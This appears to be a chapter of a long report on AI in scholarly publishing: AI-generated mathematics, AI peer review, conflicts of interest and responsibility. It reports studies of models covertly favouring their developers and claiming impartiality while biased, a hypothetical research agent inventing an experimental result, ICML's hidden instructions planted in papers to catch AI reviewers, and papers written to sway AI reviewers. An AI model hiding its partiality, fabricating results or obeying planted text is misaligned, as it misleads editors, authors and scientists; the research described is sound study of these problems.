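A week before OpenAI's October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group had asked mathematicians what responsible release would involve and received over 600 replies. The paper starts from the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

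If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, the group wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. Alman and Vassilevska Williams began to do roughly this. If nobody understands the proof, the group says the company is responsible for making sure that people come to understand it and for helping to pay for that work, but that mathematicians should direct it.

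OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice. The table compares some of the requests with what the company did, according to Constantin, Xena, Avigad and colleagues, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

| Request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Write each proof up in the style of a normal paper | Published papers that experts mostly found impenetrable |
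| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for ten results |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied some Lean code for about 45% of the papers |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository |
| Fund the work of understanding the results | Promised money for workshops, conferences and special programmes |
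| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Refused |

The group anticipated the excuse that models can't yet write or cite well enough, and replied that companies must still do the best they can with the models they have. But the group can't enforce any of this. A company that posts its own results doesn't need a journal to accept them, and it risks only the goodwill of mathematicians.

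OpenAI defended its refusal by saying it must keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools. The group fears a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. Both could be right, because tests on hard problems show what a model can do but also let a few companies take the best problems before others have the same tools.

Anthropic posted its proof, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on Hexagon, a repository that labels papers by how they were produced. The paper is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", and it lists Anthropic as its contributor. The second label is more useful than most AI disclosure statements because readers can tell from it that people may not be able to answer questions about the whole argument.

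Some mathematicians object to the work itself, not just to how companies release the results. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An association of professional mathematicians called the October release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. According to JRJ, the association objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared its statement.

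These critics mostly aren't worried that the theorems are false, so better proof checkers would not answer them. Like the editors of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, they think their subject exists partly to develop human understanding. A company could in principle address that concern by helping people understand its results. Avigad and colleagues give two examples they think were done well, OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem in geometry and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function. Other mathematicians went on to build on both results.

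### Sciences without proof checkers

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) points out that mathematicians in practice don't write out every logical step of their proofs and rely on one another's judgment. Nesterov therefore calls it a convenient lie when they say that theirs is the only field that deals in completely objective truth, while results in the natural sciences depend on believing that somebody did an experiment correctly. Lean has brought this claim much closer to the truth, but no program checks experiments or data about the world in the same way.

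Suppose the Potsdam climate paper had included a formal proof that its code calculated exactly what its statistical model specified. The proof would have passed the checker even with the false Uzbek figures, because they were an input to the code. The flaw in the data also resembles a mismatch between a formal statement and its intended meaning, since the same column measured one thing before 2000 and another afterwards.

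A formal check would have been more useful for the Oxford drought paper, whose code misread dates. If somebody had specified which dates the code should select, a program could have caught the mistake. Much of modern science consists of computation like this, and AI systems are now good enough at formal proof that such checks could become easy. In the meantime, researchers can share their data and code so others can rerun the analysis, as Hsiang's group did.

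Neither method can establish what happened in a laboratory. In the cell experiment, even a complete log would not show whether the bottle marked "solvent" contained the right solvent. The agent could make a mix-up less likely by photographing the label and testing a sample, but the test would depend on another instrument and on whoever calibrated it. If the result later looks wrong, colleagues will need to ask the person who filled the bottle.

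## Can an AI system carry out a peer reviewer's duties?

No program can check an experiment, so editors ask other researchers to look for mistakes in a paper before publishing it. Under COPE's guidelines, reviewers should review only papers they are competent to judge, keep manuscripts confidential, be fair, and give specific reasons for their criticisms. Reviewers must also be ready to answer to the editor for their judgement. AI systems now write many reviews, so there is evidence on how well they perform each of these duties.

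### Finding errors

Researchers can test a reviewer's competence by planting errors in real papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints that were too recent for the AI reviewers to have seen in training. The errors were wrong equations or numbers, misreported findings from cited papers, and general faults, such as an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper.

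Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers. The table shows the share of the astrophysics errors that six of them found. Three had only a one-sentence request to write a referee report, and the other three had long, detailed instructions.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (detailed) | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
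| GPT-5.5 (detailed) | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code (detailed) | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (one sentence) | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (one sentence) | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (one sentence) | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |

Skepthical is the team's own system. It combines models from three companies, runs code to check calculations and reads the papers that the manuscript cites. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did about as well as Skepthical (81% against 77%), probably because the models knew that literature better. The margins of error are wide, but they can't explain the gap between 12% and 71%. An editor who gave a paper to the chatbot that scored 12%, with only a one-line request, would miss nearly nine in ten errors.

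Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but never did. Skepthical was required to read them, and it found nearly half of the misreported citations.

False alarms were much rarer than in Thelwall's test, where older models reported "clear errors" in most of the papers they read. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other AI models made most of these judgments, and the only human check covered the planted errors in a single paper.

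AI reviewers are weakest at noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system found 71 and the worst, a commercial review tool, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged the omission, though a careful reviewer would have wondered whether the authors had left out results that didn't suit them. Because of the same weakness, an AI reviewer could fail to notice that a cell experiment has no solvent control.

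Neither study gave the altered papers to human reviewers, who may well have done worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier test at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. But every error in these tests was in the text of a paper, whereas the false Uzbek figures were in the data.

### Judging a whole paper

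A reviewer also has to decide which problems matter. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. On a score that combined all three, GPT-5.2 got 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper got 48.2%.

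The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, and adding a few remarks about typos lowers a reviewer's score. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. They often didn't know a subfield's usual methods, lost track of long supplementary files or exaggerated minor issues.

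*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington 2026) reports the most favourable result for AI. King and Worthington used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well for careful reviews, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. The AI reviews did better on every criterion, invented no sources and made incorrect claims roughly a third as often. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review. They also cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

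The largest trial took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

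A voluntary survey drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, where the gap was 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor issues. Authors favoured the AI reviews most strongly, possibly because those reviews had no score and so couldn't recommend rejecting their papers.

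The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance badly. The organisers' own test is consistent with this complaint. They planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, and the system found 64% of them, but only 45% of those that concerned a paper's significance. One stage of the system had found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review left some of them out.

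### Keeping manuscripts confidential

Authors show reviewers unpublished work on the understanding that they will keep it confidential. The BJPS therefore tells referees and editors never to share any part of a manuscript with AI. This ban extends to Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, so the editors can't use it to catch authors who hide their use of AI.

The ICMJE's new section on AI also requires reviewers to get the journal's permission before using AI in a review, and notes that confidentiality may prevent them from uploading a manuscript to an AI tool.

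Journals' rules on AI in peer review differ, even within one field. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft their reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool.

These rules mainly govern where the text goes. A human reviewer can leak a manuscript to a friend or steal an idea from it. With an AI system, the usual danger is that the company running it keeps the text or trains on it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading AI conference, let some of its 2026 reviewers use AI, but only tools that don't train on the text and that limit how long they keep it. An AI system can therefore carry out this duty if its operator picks a suitable service. The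 operator still made the promise of confidentiality and is at fault if the service proves unsuitable.

### Being fair

Human reviewers can be biased by an author's reputation, or hostile to findings that threaten their own. AI reviewers learn some of the same biases from human writing, and they may favour AI-written text. Authors can also write papers to sway AI reviewers, as Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports.

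An unfair AI reviewer can do more damage than an unfair person because it reads so many papers. If one referee dislikes an unusual method, the authors may get a more open-minded referee at the next journal, but if most journals use the same model, the paper faces the same dislike at each of them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms of a paper, compared with 3% for pairs of people, even though the three AI reviewers came from different companies. So a panel of AI reviewers would probably give authors less varied criticism than a panel of people.

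For this reason, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that developers should state what their tools treat as signs of quality, so that scientists can dispute it. One advantage of AI reviewers here is that an editor can give the same model the same paper under a famous name and an unknown one and see whether the review changes, which isn't feasible with a busy professor.

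### Giving reasons

Authors often receive reviews that amount to little more than "not novel". *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the ICLR conference ran in the autumn of 2024 to test whether AI could help reviewers do better. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. The system prompted the reviewer to make vague comments more specific, pointed to passages that might answer the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks, but it didn't suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

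The team randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Machine learning researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals.

Reviewers who made changes after feedback added 80 words on average, but they may have been the more conscientious ones. A fairer comparison, between all the reviews the team selected for feedback and all those it didn't, showed a difference of about 14 words. Reviewers who received feedback also had longer discussions with authors afterwards. These gains were modest, but the feedback cost only about 50 cents per review and left the judgements to the reviewers.

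Unlike the reviewer who writes only "not novel", AI systems that write whole reviews say too much. AAAI's authors and reviewers complained that the AI reviews were too long and mixed serious problems with trivial ones. This is also a failure to give reasons, because authors can't easily tell which criticisms they must answer.

### Answering for a review

A reviewer who signs off on an AI system's report is still accountable for it, and many reviewers now seem to be doing this. Pangram, whose AI detector the BJPS forbids, analysed the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference and classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found signs of AI use in more than half.

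On reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, Pangram's software never labelled a fully human review as fully AI-generated. But Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors that often classified people's reviews as AI-written when AI had only polished them. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a person's own opinion in a chatbot's words. Answerability depends on whose judgement a review contains, which the detector doesn't identify.

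ICLR requires reviewers who use AI to disclose it and holds them responsible for whatever it writes. Reviewers who submit false claims or invented references may have their own papers rejected, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

For its 2026 conference, ICML let people choose between two rules on AI use in peer review. The conservative rule banned reviewers from using AI. The permissive rule let them use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative rule, and did so for 29% of papers. Under both rules, reviewers are "always responsible for the full content of their reviews", according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*.

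To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper that only a machine would notice. It told any AI system reading the file to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that they caught 795 reviews by 506 people this way and checked each case by hand. Many of the 506 were reviewing because they had submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers because of the violations. It also removed 51 people who had used AI for more than half of their reviews.

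ICML's organisers punished 506 reviewers for using AI after agreeing not to, and said they weren't judging the quality of the reviews. The penalty worked because the reviewers had submitted papers to the same conference, which ICML could reject. An AI reviewer has no paper there, so ICML could not penalise it this way.

The method caught only reviewers careless enough to let a chatbot read the paper and copy its answer. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted to using it in at least one way the rule forbade. Some blamed their workload, and others hadn't known what was allowed.

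The organisers also ran an experiment in which they applied the conservative rule to a random tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed AI. ICML accepted 27.0% of that tenth and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. Because many reviewers ignored their rule, the experiment measured the effect of a ban, not of AI use itself. The results suggest that a ban alone changes few decisions.

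In the same survey, about 83% of reviewers who had used AI said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. So roughly one in six had sent authors at least one substantive claim that they wouldn't fully defend. The true proportion may be higher, because the survey excluded people whom the organisers had caught.

Many respondents thought conferences should stop policing AI use and hold reviewers accountable for what they submit, much as some editors propose for authors. An editor would ask a reviewer to defend a doubtful criticism, and a reviewer who couldn't would lose the right to review or submit. This seems more practical than a ban that reviewers can evade, though editors would need time to ask. Detectors would not solve a problem already seen on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, writes that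 some reviewers publish several reviews in quick succession and properly declare that they used AI. Readers can reasonably doubt that these reviewers checked the AI's work.

### Is reviewing a human activity?

Carl Bergstrom, an evolutionary biologist, and Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Nature* in 2025 that accuracy is not all that matters in peer review. As the title of their article, *AI, peer review and the human activity of science*, suggests, they see reviewing as part of doing science and not only as a way to filter out bad papers. If they are right, researchers who hand their judgement to machines lose part of doing science, even when the machines judge well.

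Reviewers who use AI could lose the thinking that goes into a review. Bergstrom told *Nature* that having a chatbot turn superficial notes into a report falls "far, far short" of adequate reviewing (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025). There is little evidence on whether this loss occurs. Of the ICML reviewers who used AI, 38% said it made them more engaged with the paper and 9% said less, but people are poor judges of skills they are slowly losing. Someone who reviews papers with a chatbot's help for ten years may never learn to find flaws without it.

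Authors may also feel that a colleague owes them a reading. Of the ICML reviewers who had avoided AI and explained why, 12% said reviewing is a job for peers, however capable machines become. Bhardwaj (2026) makes the same point about judgement in general in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*. The BJPS rules partly reflect this view. They forbid referees to formulate a report with AI and strongly discourage them from polishing one with it, because authors would generally prefer to read the referee's own words.

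Reviewers also help decide what their field should care about. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes that machines check the experimental record and people judge whether the research is worth pursuing. Kostakos grants that a model might choose a field's goals as rationally as people do, but still wants people to choose them. That is a better reason to leave this decision to people than AI reviewers' current weakness at judging significance, which developers may well fix.

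Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman are persuasive about why people should keep reviewing, but their argument doesn't show that AI should stay out of the process. The ICLR trial is a counterexample to that claim, because AI feedback led reviewers to write clearer reviews and have longer discussions with authors. The argument also assumes that the reviewer does the work. A referee who skims a paper and writes two lines learns nothing and doesn't help the authors.

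### When human reviewers are scarce or careless

Good reviewing is in short supply. ICML submissions grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AAAI needed more than 28,000 people to run its review, nearly three times as many as the year before. Thakkar and colleagues cite a survey of 11,800 researchers in which 98% called peer review essential, but only 55% were satisfied with the reviews they received.

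AI reviews are easiest to justify when authors ask for them before submitting. Authors can share their own manuscript with any service without breaching confidentiality. They know the work well enough to dismiss a wrong criticism, and they are responsible for the paper anyway. *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, a survey of authors who received both human and AI reviews, reserves the term "peer review" for reviews by people and calls the others "AI reviews". Two of its authors founded the AI platform they tested, so they had no commercial reason to understate what it does.

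Using AI in place of a missing referee is harder to defend, because the editor has to decide whether the criticisms are right, and an editor outside the subfield may not be able to tell a real mathematical error from one of the many false alarms. AAAI avoided this problem by keeping at least two human reviewers on each paper. In the survey, 49% of its reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 47% agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to catch. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

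AI reviewers could also read the published papers that, on Hull's account, go unchecked because nobody needs them enough. The best model in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents per paper, so a journal could afford to screen everything it has ever printed. Someone would then have to find out which of the flagged problems were real and write to the authors.

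## Can an AI system have a conflict of interest, and declare it?

Journals expect reviewers, like authors, to disclose any stake they have in a paper. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* says that a conflict can exist when a secondary interest, such as financial gain, may influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as the validity of research. The World Association of Medical Editors' *Conflict of Interest in Peer-Reviewed Medical Journals* also counts interests that others could reasonably see as an undue influence.

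A conflict of interest differs from a bias. A statistician who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when she reviews its trial, even if her review is fair, while a referee who is too easily impressed by elegant prose is biased but has no conflict. Journals ask about ties such as shareholdings because readers can't observe bias directly. The European Association of Science Editors' *Declaration of competing interests* says that declaring a tie doesn't imply bias and that anyone in doubt should declare it.

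### Whose interest is it?

People can have conflicts of interest even when they have nothing to gain themselves. An editor would want to know that a referee is the author's sister, because loyalty can distort judgment as much as money can. So an AI system may have something to declare even though it has no salary, shares or career.

An AI system also has a tie of this kind, because a company with its own interests built it and shaped its judgment. This matters even if the model doesn't care about the company. Editors would want to know if a drug company had built the instrument that measured the effects of its own drug, though nobody would say the instrument had a conflict. For current AI systems, it is usually more accurate to say that the developer or operator has the conflict and that it affects the model's judgment. A model trained to seek computing time, and given more of it for favourable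 reviews, would have a conflict of its own.

Three things can skew a model's judgment: the developer's commercial interests, the operator's instructions, and biases that the model acquired in training.

### Do models favour their developers?

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts, including one that asked whether a story was grounds for a boycott, and had other models score how favourable each answer was to the company. They estimated how much more favourably models treated bad news about their own company, after allowing for differences between models, stories and prompts. On their scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 means a model always defends its own company and never defends any other.

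| Company | Partiality towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Most of these effects are too small to notice in a single answer. One cause is uneven scepticism. Anthropic's models seemed to doubt that a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. A referee who demanded more proof of criticism than of praise would be biased in the same way.

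Finke and Casper can't tell why the four companies' models are partial. A company might intend it or cause it by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing. A model might also protect its developer's reputation for reasons of its own. The companies' newest models were the least partial, which may mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

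Partiality can also affect which research a model cites. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user with an interesting job at one AI company had a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to take the duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited that paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. In the first case, it also described the paper as more supportive of leaving.

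GPT models showed no such bias on this question, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the tests may catch Claude's failings better than those of other models.

Neither team had models review scientific papers about their own developers. In the closest test, Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of four answers to each question. A single model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models at random. On questions about mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and the one labelled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time. An unbiased grader would have chosen each 25% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured its own company on a set of general questions but not on the proofs. Telling the agents to load only what they needed for a fair assessment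 removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it from both, so hiding names seems to work for AI reviewers as well as human ones.

### What operators can add

Operators can give a model a new interest just by changing its instructions. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes chatbots that researchers instructed to work personalised advertisements into their answers. The chatbots' performance fell by only about 2% on some standard tests, so an editor who checked a model's accuracy could easily miss such an instruction.

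In 2025 a senior engineer at xAI said that someone had changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, so that it would ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk runs xAI, which was both Grok's developer and its operator.

An operator may be able to change which company a model favours. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company linked to whatever identity the researchers gave them. When told they were Kingo, a fictional model, they preferred its fictional maker, Ramp AI. If a publisher runs a model under its own brand name, the model may favour the publisher instead of its real developer.

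### A taste for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer text written by AI. They took products, scientific papers and films, and paired a person's description of each with one that a model had written. Five models then chose between the two, seeing each pair in both orders. For the papers, the models read two abstracts and recommended one for a literature review. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the results were:

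| Item | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people matters because GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. But only 13 people took part, so the figures for people are rough.

A model could prefer AI-written text in general or just its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One explanation, which Żatuchin cites from earlier work, is that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

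Newer models do seem to favour their own work when they judge longer answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight did this, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest.

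A model that ranks its own medical advice first may do so because it agrees with the advice, as a doctor would with their own, rather than out of vanity. Żatuchin makes a similar point about another experiment. Either way, a model that agrees with its own mistakes is a poor judge of its own work.

Models can also favour their own answers when there is no room for opinion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. A panel of models from five families was still biased, but less so.

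Other researchers find less self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared models' apparent self-preference with the amount their general unreliability as judges would produce. On a set of mathematics problems, unreliability accounted for almost 99% of the apparent self-preference. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured themselves after unreliability was taken into account.

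The most relevant experiment on peer review is *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It collected 100 papers that people had submitted to the ICLR conference and had a system built on DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. Three AI reviewers scored the AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on a 10-point scale. The gap is more concerning than its size suggests because the system ran no experiments and instead reported its predictions of what the results would be.

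Li and colleagues then showed people the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, people and AI reviewers probably disagree less on typical papers. GPT-5.5 favoured the DeepSeek-written papers more than DeepSeek's own model did, which fits Żatuchin's idea of a shared taste.

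A model's preference for familiar prose is a bias, like a referee's preference for elegant writing. It leads to a conflict of interest when someone who stands to gain from the bias chooses the judge. On a medical benchmark, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did, so a developer that let its model grade itself would get a flattering result. This bias also affects research on AI reviewing. King and Worthington relied partly on GPT-5.5 to compare AI reviews with human ones, so the verdicts of the former journal editors in their study deserve more weight than GPT-5.5's.

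### What can a model declare?

Żatuchin's paper contains a good example of a person declaring a conflict of interest. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, explains that the paper's question bears on that business, and asks readers to weigh the analysis accordingly.

Some AI systems already do something like declaring a conflict of interest. In Finke and Casper's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 once mentioned that Anthropic had made it and told the user to "take my analysis with appropriate skepticism on that account". In another answer it refused to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic, citing a conflict of interest. Only two of the 21 models, both from Anthropic, volunteered such warnings, and only in a small fraction of their answers. Finke and Casper suggest that developers train models to give these warnings routinely.

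Models don't yet reliably declare conflicts of interest. In the job-offer test, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its answers were less biased in the second case, but an Anthropic employee giving the same advice would have had to declare the tie in both cases. Most of the other models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of answers.

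Models have even more trouble reporting how biased they are. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, adding that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. Claude models often kept adjusting their estimate until it triggered the good donation, while claiming in their reasoning to be impartial. Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. The Claude models may have meant to be fair and failed to notice that they weren't. The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing many answers to different versions of the question, which a model writing one answer cannot do.

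People are also bad at declaring their interests. Akl and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies that checked authors' financial disclosures against databases of payments. In the median study, 81% of authors made inaccurate disclosures. Some may have been confused about what to report. The researchers could not have found these errors by taking the authors' word, and AI systems need the same kind of outside check.

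### Reviewing a study that criticises the developer

Suppose an editor uses an OpenAI model to review the study by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT praised retracted papers without mentioning the retractions. An OpenAI employee asked to review the study would declare their job, their shares and any work on ChatGPT. Someone who had left the company two years earlier would declare their former job, since EASE's guidance covers the past 36 months. In either case, the editor would probably find another referee.

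The model could write that OpenAI built it and that the study criticises an OpenAI product. This would be useful, provided that the model could correctly identify its developer and the editor's software passed the statement on to the authors. But nobody could hold the model to account for leaving the statement out.

Editors can declare more. They know which model they chose and what instructions they gave it, and can find out whether their publisher has a commercial agreement with OpenAI. They could tell the authors all this along with the review. Authors who knew the model in advance could object to it, just as they might object to a human referee with a grudge.

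OpenAI knows things the editor doesn't, such as whether it trained the model on its own publicity material and whether its internal tests have found partiality. It could publish this information once for each model, and editors could pass it on. But OpenAI also has the conflict of interest, so someone else would need to check its statement.

The editor could test the model for bias by replacing "ChatGPT" with "Gemini" throughout the paper, having the model review each version fifty times, and comparing the scores. If the ChatGPT version scored lower, the editor would have evidence of partiality in this case. The test could still miss a bias if the model recognised the study from its training data. Even if the test found no bias, the tie would need to be declared, because the ICMJE considers apparent conflicts as important as actual ones.

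Switching to a Google model wouldn't solve the problem, because Google competes with OpenAI and could benefit from the criticism. A Google employee would have to declare that interest. Using models from several companies might balance these interests, but it would not remove a bias that the models share. Li and colleagues compared papers about the failures and risks of AI with papers proposing new methods, matched so that human reviewers had given both the same scores. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored the critical papers lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points out of 10. Li and colleagues speculate that this is because developers train models to be positive. Thelwall's paper would probably face the same bias from any of the three, so the editor should ask a person without ties to these companies to judge how much it matters.

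## If the AI system cannot answer for its work, who does?

Suppose the research agent in the cell experiment never ran the solvent control and made up the clean result in its summary. The team published the finding, and another laboratory spent a year trying to build on it. The operator neither asked for nor expected an invented result. The company that built the model had never heard of the experiment. Somebody still has to explain what happened, correct the paper and perhaps make amends to the other laboratory.

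### Too little responsibility or too much?

Many philosophers worry that there may be nobody to blame when an AI system causes harm. They speak of a responsibility gap when no human had enough control over the system, or enough knowledge to foresee the harm, to be responsible for it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, notes that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* summarises an essay warning that heavy reliance on AI agents in science, particularly medicine, may leave no human clearly responsible for errors and fabrications.

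Kiener argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who took every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's family an account of what happened and some acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He calls this strict moral answerability.

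His argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, when a precaution fails, the driver should do the next best thing, which includes answering the family's questions. Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment.

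Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for weaknesses, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, designers decided which alerts a user would see, and the user paid more or less attention. Many of them have to answer for the accident because they may have contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it.

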